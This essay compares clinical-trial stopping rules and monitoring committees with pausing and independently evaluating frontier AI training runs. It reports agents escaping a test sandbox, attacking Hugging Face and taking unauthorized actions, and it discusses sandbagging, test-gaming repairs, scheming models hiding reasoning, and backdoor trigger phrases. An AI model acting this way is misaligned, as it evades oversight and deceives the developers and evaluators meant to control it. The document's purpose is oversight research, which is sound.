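Doctors in the 1980s knew that people with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors widely prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs did prevent deaths. Its investigators first gave patients a drug and kept those whose extra beats it suppressed, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The extra beats were a surrogate measure, which stands in for the outcome people care about. The drugs had already succeeded on that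 measure before the comparison began.

In April 1989, the investigators stopped the parts of the trial that tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. According to their final report, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Hardly anyone had expected the drugs to cause harm, and the trial's designers had planned to test only for benefit, but its monitoring board added a boundary for harm before it saw any results.

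Every capability evaluation is a surrogate for harm, which testers cannot measure directly. If a developer responds to an alarming score by fine-tuning the model to fail the dangerous task, the score can drop below the threshold while the danger remains, because the model may have learned only to refuse or to fail that particular test. After any training meant to remove an ability, testers therefore need a different test, preferably one in which they try to restore the ability by further fine-tuning.

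### Dose escalation

A training run is more like the first trials of a cancer drug in people than like a large trial comparing two treatments. Investigators start with a low dose and raise it in steps, expecting each dose to be more toxic than the last. They judge each dose mainly on the patients who received it, much as a developer has to judge each checkpoint on its own results.

The traditional method is the 3+3 rule. Investigators give a dose to three patients. If none has a severe side effect, the next group gets a higher dose. If one does, investigators treat three more patients at the same dose and escalate only if none of the new patients has a severe side effect. If two or more patients at a dose have one, they stop escalating. When a dose causes severe side effects in a share p of patients, the chance of escalating is (1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

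| Share of patients for whom the dose is toxic | Chance that investigators escalate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 50% | 17% |

Under this rule, investigators still move to a higher dose 17% of the time when the current dose is toxic to half of patients. They accept this because larger groups would expose more people to possible harm. AI testers don't have that reason to keep samples small, since they can make 300 or 3,000 attempts in a contained environment. A developer that let training continue after only three failed attempts would be adopting the method's greatest weakness without needing to.

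The spacing of doses is more worth copying. In a common scheme, investigators first double the dose, then raise it by about 67%, 50%, 40% and 33%, repeating the 33% increase after that. Applying these increases to compute in the example run puts evaluations on about days 6, 12.5, 21, 31, 44, 58 and 78. Two of them fall between day 30, when the model passes the 2% alert threshold, and day 53, when it passes the 10% capability threshold. Evaluating at each doubling of compute takes two fewer evaluations in total but puts only one in that period.

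Newer designs replace the 3+3 rule with a statistical model of toxicity. In escalation with overdose control, which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks introduced in 1998, patients get the highest dose whose estimated chance of being too toxic is no more than a fixed limit, often 25%. A developer could similarly forecast when the model will cross the threshold, and continue training only while the estimated chance that it has already crossed stays within a limit chosen in advance. That limit would probably have to be far below 25%, because a dangerous model may do much wider harm than an overdose, which harms one patient.

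The 3+3 rule counts side effects during the first few weeks and can miss those that appear later, just as a test can miss an ability that better prompts would bring out. The comparison is also limited because investigators can go back to a lower dose, while a developer that returns to an earlier checkpoint still has the later weights unless it deletes them. Anyone who has stolen those weights still has them too.

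### Responses between continuing and stopping

A developer that can only continue or stop training will be reluctant to act on weak evidence. A graded set of responses lets it take a less disruptive step early. The triggers below are one possible set for the example run.

| Response | Trigger in the example run | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Test again | Two or more successes in 300 attempts | Training continues while testers work |
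| Tighten security | Twelve or more successes in 1,000 new attempts | The ability keeps growing |
| Slow training | The forecast crossing comes before stronger safeguards will be ready | The forecast may be wrong |
| Pause | 22 or more successes in 300 attempts, so testers cannot rule out a 10% rate | The developer still holds the weights |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The rate is above 10%, and the developer can change the training that caused it | The ability may come back |
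| Stop | The rate is above 10%, with no adequate safeguards in prospect | Other developers may continue |

Slowing down is useful when safeguards are late but not very late. On day 33, the developer forecasts a crossing on day 56. If it needs 30 days to strengthen security, it will be ready on day 63, a week too late. At half the compute per day, the forecast crossing moves to day 79. The true crossing would move from day 53 to day 73, so security would still be ready in time despite the forecast error. Slowing down does nothing if the developer uses the extra time to improve its algorithms and the model learns as fast as before.

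Returning to an earlier checkpoint makes sense only if the developer then changes the data or method, because otherwise training will probably produce the same ability again. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the company's 2025 policy, treats a return to the previous checkpoint as the ideal response to a model at the Critical level, with deletion if necessary. It also criticizes OpenAI for reducing its four risk levels to two, High and Critical, because the lower levels had helped readers see how far a model had moved towards danger. A developer that wants to respond in stages needs some thresholds low enough to trigger the milder responses.

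In some companies' policies, the response already depends on which safeguard is missing. Under G42's policy, as METR quotes it, the company restricts deployment if it cannot protect a model against misuse, and pauses development if it cannot secure the weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy started with temporary measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those could not reduce the risk enough, the company would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights.

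### The example run under a strict rule

Suppose the developer continues training only if at most one of 300 attempts succeeds. A checkpoint with a true success rate of x then passes with probability (1 − x)³⁰⁰ + 300x(1 − x)²⁹⁹. At the 2% alert threshold, a checkpoint passes 1.7% of the time.

| Look | Day | True success rate | Chance of an alarm at this look | Chance that the first alarm comes here |
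|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 12.5 | 0.1% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 25 | 1% | 80% | 77% |
| 4 | 50 | 8% | nearly 100% | 19% |

An alarm almost always comes by day 50, before the model crosses the capability threshold on day 53. In about four runs out of five, it comes by day 25, when the true rate is at most half the alert threshold. In the remaining fifth, the developer correctly clears the day-25 checkpoint and learns nothing more until the true rate is 8%.

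The three-day margin is partly luck. If the ability followed the same curve but arrived 7% sooner, the model would cross the capability threshold just before the day-50 look. Its true rate on day 25 would be only 1.3%, and the model would pass the day-25 look about 10% of the time. This is close to the worst case for a curve of this shape. If the ability arrived 20% sooner, the day-25 rate would be about 2%, and the strict rule would catch it 98% of the time.

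The planned follow-up test uses 1,000 new attempts and clears the model if at most 11 succeed. Testers will clear the day-25 checkpoint this way about 70% of the time, which avoids a needless halt. But when the ability arrives 7% sooner, the chance that the model reaches the capability threshold without an alarm that stands rises from 10% to about 44%. Testers are right to clear a model at 1.3%, which is below the alert threshold, but it is a mistake to then let it train for another 25 days. A developer that clears a model only after a second test should schedule the next test sooner, as the forecast for day 33 does in the example run.

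The figure of 1.7% depends on several assumptions, and ordinary failures can raise it a great deal.

| Situation | Chance that a model with a true rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 1.7% |
| Testers may repeat the test up to five times and use the best result | 8% |
| The model always succeeds on 2% of task versions and never on the rest, and testers try 30 versions ten times each | 55% |
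| The testers' methods bring out only a quarter of the model's true success rate | 56% |

Deliberate failure can defeat the rule even when the true rate is high. If the day-50 checkpoint failed on purpose in 90% of attempts, it would pass 31% of the time. The calculation also assumes that results arrive immediately, but a ten-day test would take longer than the three days to spare.

The rule would also fail, whatever the cut-off, if ability jumped abruptly between two evaluations. If the one task that testers use is a poor proxy for the real danger, none of these numbers reliably reflects that danger.

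### What companies promised

METR found conditions for halting development in eight company policies, and these conditions differ widely. Under its policy, Meta will pause when a model appears uniquely able to make a catastrophic attack possible, and then investigate whether other obstacles remain. This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because Meta pauses before confirming the danger. Microsoft promises to pause if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. NVIDIA's policy mentions only mechanisms to pause "when necessary".

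Google DeepMind's text describes when a model poses an acceptable risk for further development. A model can qualify if the company judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches the security of similar models. A developer could meet that condition even if security was poor across the industry. Magic's trigger is a score on a public programming test, which leaves much less room for interpretation.

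At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Taken literally, this clause would let development resume once the specification was written, although the framework separately requires safeguards during development.

Anthropic's commitment changed the most. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If a model in pretraining matched the capabilities of one that already needed stronger security, the company would pause training until it had that security.

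The commitment was weaker than many readers thought because a footnote contained an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but a later version allowed this if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

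On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which the company's policy then defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. But it said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

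A developer most needs a rule about uncertainty in this situation. If "cannot confidently rule out" counts as crossing the threshold, Anthropic was at least close to having to produce the full written case the threshold required, explaining how it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals, but if only a positive finding counts, it had no such obligation. Publishing the sabotage report was a sensible middle course, but the company chose it for itself.

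Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. The new version dropped the entry-level threshold and the implied promise to pause. It kept a higher threshold, based on a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, still commits the company to delay development in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model above the higher threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and Anthropic has yet to match them. An ability to help with biological weapons would not by itself trigger either commitment.

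Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, it would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to leave the overall pace unchanged.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

Companies did slow down in 2026, sometimes at considerable cost. The written policies explain little of it.

| Measure | What prompted it | Did it follow a rule written in advance? |
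|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning, August | Signs of a Critical cyber ability, and an attack by its agents | Partly: a halt clause existed, but OpenAI did not say it was applying it |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier reinforcement learning, announced in August | Unauthorised actions during tests | No |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | An agent's escape from its test environment | Only for the flagged activity |
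| Anthropic's delay to pretraining, November | The company's view that its safety standard was too low | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, November | Each new frontier model | Yes, for future models |

OpenAI came closest to having a rule for its situation. Its framework called for a halt at the Critical level, and its tests of Astra could not rule out that level. But its August pause was only partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and some Astra training under stricter security. It was also responding to its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, so outsiders can't tell what it would have done because of the test result alone.

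At the same time, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company can have decent reasons to revise a rule once it can see the situation the rule was meant for. But investigators who rewrote a trial's stopping rule as their results approached the boundary would have trouble convincing anyone that the results had not influenced the change.

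OpenAI introduced one precise rule in August. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. However, the rule covers behaviour during training and testing, and sets no response to a high capability score.

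In September, an agent that OpenAI had given a search task found a gap in the network filter around its training environment and contacted a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and reviewers stepped in three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its whole latest generation of models, not just the activity that had set off the alert. It decided to abandon the affected run and start a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task. The old run had already penalised such escapes, so continuing it would have relied on a method that had just failed.

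Anthropic's summer pauses also followed incidents. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company stopped its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still awaited review or better monitoring. Anthropic had earlier argued that it would not immediately need to pause as long as its safeguards were followed. A capability threshold would not have covered the causes Anthropic gives for the incidents in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026): a failure of operational security, and models that explained away evidence or accepted harm while pursuing a narrow task.

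The November delay was different because no incident prompted it. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive said the next generation required a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The company has not said publicly what result would satisfy it. It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

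As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of both measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small mainly because research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start in January with better methods than it had in November.

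| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that developers keep up the wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress. The estimate for the longer version, which Anthropic's chief executive proposed for legislation, also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, a short wait that applies to every model can matter more than a longer one-time delay, because AI then contributes to each round of research a little later.

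Anthropic said it wanted the delay in order to improve security, so two or three days is also the wrong measure of its success. If engineers spend six weeks making the weights harder to steal, the next model will be better protected from the start, even if dangerous abilities arrive no later. The delay fails if security is much the same in January.

### Fixed rules and judgment

A rule fixed in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away and lets outsiders see when a company has broken its commitment. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the summer's pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of ad-hoc decisions. Predictability also matters to competitors, because a company that would slow down if its rivals did needs some way to know that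 they will.

But rules set early can be wrong. In 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had come to believe that the level it first chose did not require them. It also stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The incidents behind most of the 2026 pauses would not have triggered a rule based on test scores, so staff had to recognise that something was wrong and act.

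A rule with burdensome consequences can also bias the evidence used to apply it. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The same pressure could affect how thoroughly testers look for the capability, and the reversed rule only partly counters it.

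Competition is the main argument for keeping rules flexible. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others train without strong safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up half of a three-month lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely.

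The argument has merit, but every leading company can make it at the same time, and then nobody pauses, however dangerous the models become. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real and conclude that Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They note that pausing would have credibly signaled that the company considered the risks serious, but they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The commercial cost of slowing down may also be smaller than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, although one day's trading is weak evidence.

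An agreement among developers, such as the proposed common limits on pretraining loss, would ease the pressure on each of them. Lifland doubts that such an agreement should depend on capability thresholds and safety arguments, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle disputes about them. He prefers limits on how much computing power companies devote to AI research, which outsiders could measure more easily.

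A single developer can still combine rules with judgment by making it easier to pause training than to continue it. Staff should be free to pause earlier than the rule requires, over any concern. Continuing after a failed test should require a written explanation and approval from someone who does not run the training. In the example run, a manager could pause training on day 12.5 because of one strange transcript, but would need to run the follow-up test before continuing after two successes on day 25.

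The rule should also set the conditions for ending a pause. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. A paused training run needs similar criteria, such as a completed security upgrade and a fresh test of the saved checkpoint. Without them, the pressure to restart grows every day, and the company is likely to end the pause out of impatience.

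## Independent monitoring of a training run

Many large clinical trials have independent monitors. AI companies began bringing outside evaluators into their offices in the autumn of 2026. These evaluators have a weaker position than a trial's monitors, and most don't study dangerous capabilities.

### How a data monitoring committee works

A data monitoring committee is a group of as few as three people, mostly doctors and statisticians, who examine a clinical trial's results while it is running and advise whether it should continue. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance recommends committees mainly for large trials of treatments meant to save lives or prevent serious illness, and most trials don't have one. The sponsor, usually the drug company that pays for the trial, normally appoints the members.

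Before the committee sees any results, it and the sponsor agree on a charter. The charter sets out when the committee will meet, which reports it will receive, who else may see them, and how members must declare conflicts of interest. It usually includes the stopping rules the committee will apply. Members should not own shares in the company or treat patients in the trial. The FDA also advises caution about people with strong views on the treatment, since a doctor who has spent years promoting a drug may find it hard to recommend stopping the trial.

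The committee receives two reports for each meeting. The open report covers matters such as recruitment and data quality for all patients combined, and the sponsor may read it. The closed report compares the treatments, and only the committee and the statistician who prepared it see it. The FDA prefers that statistician to come from outside the sponsor, because an employee who knows the results could reveal them by accident or let them influence later decisions about the analysis.

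The sponsor runs the trial without knowing which treatment is ahead. If investigators knew that the drug was ahead, some would hesitate to enrol patients who might get the placebo. A sponsor that knew the drug was behind might find reasons to change what counts as success. After a closed session, the committee normally tells the sponsor only whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

The sponsor may refuse this advice, but the FDA expects sponsors to report any recommendation that concerns patients' safety and can halt a trial, so a sponsor that ignores a warning takes a considerable risk. In 2024, the FDA published a draft revision of its guidance that keeps this structure. It addresses the growing use of committees in smaller trials, committees that oversee several trials of one product, and trials whose design changes partway through.

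### Evidence from trials

Most of the evidence on how well monitoring committees work comes from comparisons and individual cases rather than experiments. In 1987, Green, Fleming and O'Fallon compared cancer trials whose investigators regularly saw interim results with similar trials in which only a committee saw them. When investigators saw the results, recruitment was more likely to decline, some trials stopped early without a clear answer, and some early positive findings did not hold up. The comparison was small and involved different research organisations, so the committees may not explain all of the difference.

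A later trial shows the damage a leak can do. Orexigen was testing whether its obesity drug, naltrexone combined with bupropion, increased heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among about 8,900 patients. At the first look, 35 patients on the drug and 59 on the placebo had had one of these events. The company had this result because regulators needed it to decide on the drug's approval, and in 2015 it disclosed the figures through a patent. By the halfway point, the totals were 90 and 102, which meant that 55 events had occurred on the drug since the first look and only 43 on the placebo. The trial ended early after the disclosure, so it never gave a reliable answer.

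A committee can also correct a sponsor in public. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring board, which a government institute had set up, told the company and health officials that the figure relied on outdated data. A few days later, AstraZeneca reported 76% from a fuller analysis. The change was small, but the board could force the correction only because it had seen the data and could report to someone other than the company.

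### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, six METR staff began working inside Anthropic with what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company compares the arrangement to regulators stationing resident examiners in the largest banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably remove them.

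METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. A trial committee usually has less freedom to speak publicly while a trial is under way.

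The access appears to include models in training. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Anthropic's original pledge, which covers "training pipelines and processes" as well as completed models. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe models during training. This access is still weaker than a charter, which would entitle METR to test a given checkpoint on a given date and to receive the result before Anthropic decided whether to continue.

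### External review under Anthropic's policy

METR was already reviewing the periodic Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes under its policy before it began working inside the company. For the August 2026 report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

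The public and private versions of Anthropic's report gave different impressions of how much AI had sped up the company's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but below a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the figure was to two, which an outside reviewer with access to the private version could tell them.

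METR also published its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a much broader right than the October terms give it. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. The public therefore knows roughly what METR concluded but cannot check much of the reasoning.

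METR had faced the same problem in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) read the unredacted report and assessed the redactions, including their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. That review appeared a month after the report. The review of the August report covered models as of a date 113 days before it appeared, a delay longer than the whole example run. Reviews this slow can correct the record and improve the next report, but they come too late to stop a training run.

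METR also reviewed several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models during a fixed four-week window. The window was not tied to any release, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by keeping a model internal. But a model that started training after the window closed would not be reviewed until the next window.

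### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI reports that since GPT-4 it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints before deployment, and that outsiders tested GPT-5 for abilities such as offensive hacking and planning laboratory work. In September 2026, its chief executive promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

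Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for signs that a model subverts attempts to align or control it, during training and testing and when OpenAI's own staff use it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms in detail. Apollo will see selected training checkpoints, training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

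METR's assignment at OpenAI is to study misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample checkpoints from the run, read transcripts from training and testing, and choose what to investigate within agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor and debug training runs. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

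Transluce, a non-profit research group, has the narrowest access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, but cannot publish results about unreleased models. They can report which requests for further access OpenAI refused, and they will send an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

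| Evaluator | What it can see of training | Main limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Redactions in categories fixed in advance |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected checkpoints, training data and records of interventions | Redaction of confidential evidence; OpenAI must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
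| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large run | Redaction of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transcripts from earlier training runs | Redactions, and nothing on unreleased models |

Critics argued that OpenAI had not kept its chief executive's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. This is a serious weakness, because an employee with a concern may not want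 the company to know about it. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

All four assignments concern how models behave or whether OpenAI's tests and monitors would detect bad behaviour. None includes checking whether a checkpoint has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, so an outsider could be inside OpenAI throughout a run like the example run and never see the 24 successes on day 50. METR can already sample the checkpoints of one run, and giving it the capability test results as well would be a fairly small extension.

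### Money and independence

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly to pay for risk assessments. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding this work. One of its criteria is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

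Gyges argues that METR can't act as a meaningful check on Anthropic, whatever the formal terms of their arrangement. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client would often have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and, above all, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

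METR's record since then partly answers this. In November, it publicly questioned Anthropic's position on the early warning threshold, when the company would surely have preferred agreement. Social ties can still affect which questions evaluators think to ask, and one disagreement can't rule that out. The point about authority seems stronger. A trial's sponsor also appoints and usually pays its committee, but a regulator backs the committee's advice. Voluntary evaluators have only their right to publish and to leave, and a group that has spent years negotiating access will be reluctant to leave.

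Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings don't influence decisions about development. A trial sponsor can reject its committee's advice but has to receive it first. An AI developer could at least promise to wait for its evaluators' opinion at each planned look and to publish its reasons if it disagreed.

### Examining the training run itself

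In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed that outsiders routinely examine how a developer trained its model, as well as the finished model. It called this a training-run assessment and described three levels of access.

The shallowest form of monitoring is testing intermediate checkpoints. In one version, outsiders send a fixed set of tests, the developer runs them, and the outsiders receive the transcripts. In the other, outsiders query the checkpoints directly, so they can change their questions based on what they find. Direct access is more useful because elicitation is difficult, and a team that can only send a fixed prompt can't correct it when it fails. Apollo thinks developers could start running outsiders' tests immediately.

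In a data inspection, evaluators read the examples used for fine-tuning, the tasks and scoring rules used in reinforcement learning, and the model's own attempts at those tasks. They could then find out whether the developer had rewarded a bad behaviour, which a test of the checkpoint can't establish. The behaviour is much harder to fix if hundreds of tasks each encouraged it slightly than if it came from one faulty dataset, which the developer can remove. Apollo suspects that developers under pressure tend to prefer the explanation that a single dataset was at fault.

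In a process review, the developer records each time it intervened in the run, what prompted the intervention and what it did. Apollo argues that many reasonable repairs can add up to something harmful. Suppose a developer finds alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and trains the model on examples with more reassuring reasoning. After enough rounds, this has nearly the same effect as training the model to hide its reasoning. A reviewer who had only the final model and all of its training data would not know how many rounds there had been or what prompted them.

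These assessments are worth doing only if training runs contain evidence that final models lack. Apollo's main argument concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. When a model first learns to behave well only to protect such a goal, it will probably have to reason about this in writing, and will sometimes misjudge when it is safe to misbehave. Further training then corrects the mistakes that reveal the goal. It also shortens the written reasoning, because developers often penalise length, and makes what remains sound more innocent. By the end of the run, the model could still have the goal with most of the evidence gone.

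The account is plausible but untested as a whole. Apollo thought it somewhat more likely than not that scheming would be detectable during training and much harder to detect afterwards, but it acknowledged considerable uncertainty. It pointed out that, on one of Apollo's own sets of tests, GPT-5.6 mentioned less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. This might mean that the newer model no longer needs to spell the thought out, or that it suspects a test less often, which Apollo finds less likely.

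The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities. A model that can break into computer systems halfway through training can usually still do so at the end, so a good final test should catch it. The test could miss the ability if reinforcement learning has made the model's attempts less varied, or if the developer has trained the model to hide the ability unless a user supplies a secret phrase. That phrase would appear in the training data, but a tester would be very unlikely to guess it. The stronger reason to monitor capabilities mid-run is that a checkpoint with these capabilities is itself dangerous to possess, whatever the final model is like.

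Apollo Research has an interest in this debate. It said in July that it intended to provide such assessments, and by November it had its pilot at OpenAI. It also became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, in January. This interest is no reason to dismiss the proposal, but a sceptic would want someone else to test the claim that evidence disappears. A developer could test this cheaply by giving one outside team the checkpoints from an old run and another team only the final model, then comparing what they found.

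Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final checkpoint could not have prevented the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, because the attack happened much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's controls as much as on the model. The argument about timing is convincing, but it doesn't show that an embedded team would have noticed the problem, since OpenAI's own staff were already there.

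### The firewall problem

The sponsor of a clinical trial doesn't see interim results, which does little harm because nobody intends to change the treatment during the trial. Developers, however, change a model throughout training, and they can't repair faults they don't know about. But a developer that sees every result can also keep adjusting the model until it passes the test, whether or not it is still dangerous.

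For example, suppose a test exposes a fault. In this invented case, each attempted repair has a 50% chance of removing the fault, a 30% chance of teaching the model to pass the test without removing the fault, and a 20% chance of changing nothing. If the developer keeps trying until the model passes, 37.5% of the models that pass (30 out of every 80) will still have the fault.

Suppose an outside group runs a different test, which the developer has never seen and which detects a surviving fault 80% of the time. Among models that pass both tests, about 11% still have the fault. If the developer gets the transcripts of the outside test and also trains on them, that test gradually becomes less able to detect the fault, and the share rises back towards 37.5%.

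Held-out tests like this one are the closest thing to a trial's closed report. The outsiders keep the tasks and tell the developer only whether the model passed. If it fails, the developer knows that something is wrong but not what. The outsiders could release half of the tasks to help the developer fix the problem and keep the rest for the next test. Releasing half each time would shrink a set of 40 tasks to five after three failures, so somebody has to keep writing new ones. The outsiders also need a way to run the tests without leaving copies on the developer's machines, or at least a promise that nobody will train on them.

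One form of delayed disclosure gives the company time to fix findings before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it doesn't help maintain the firewall, because the developer sees the finding first and has time to change the model so that the finding no longer appears. If the published report covers only the repaired model, readers won't learn how the repair worked.

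The other kind of delay would keep results from the developer for a while, as a clinical trial does. A developer could not reasonably accept this for an alarm about a dangerous capability, because its staff would go on using the model and guarding its weights without extra precautions. A workable compromise is to immediately tell the security team and the people who can pause the run, but to keep the transcripts from the people who choose the training data until outsiders have tested the repaired model. In a large company, these are different people, but it is harder to say whether they would keep such a secret from one another under pressure.

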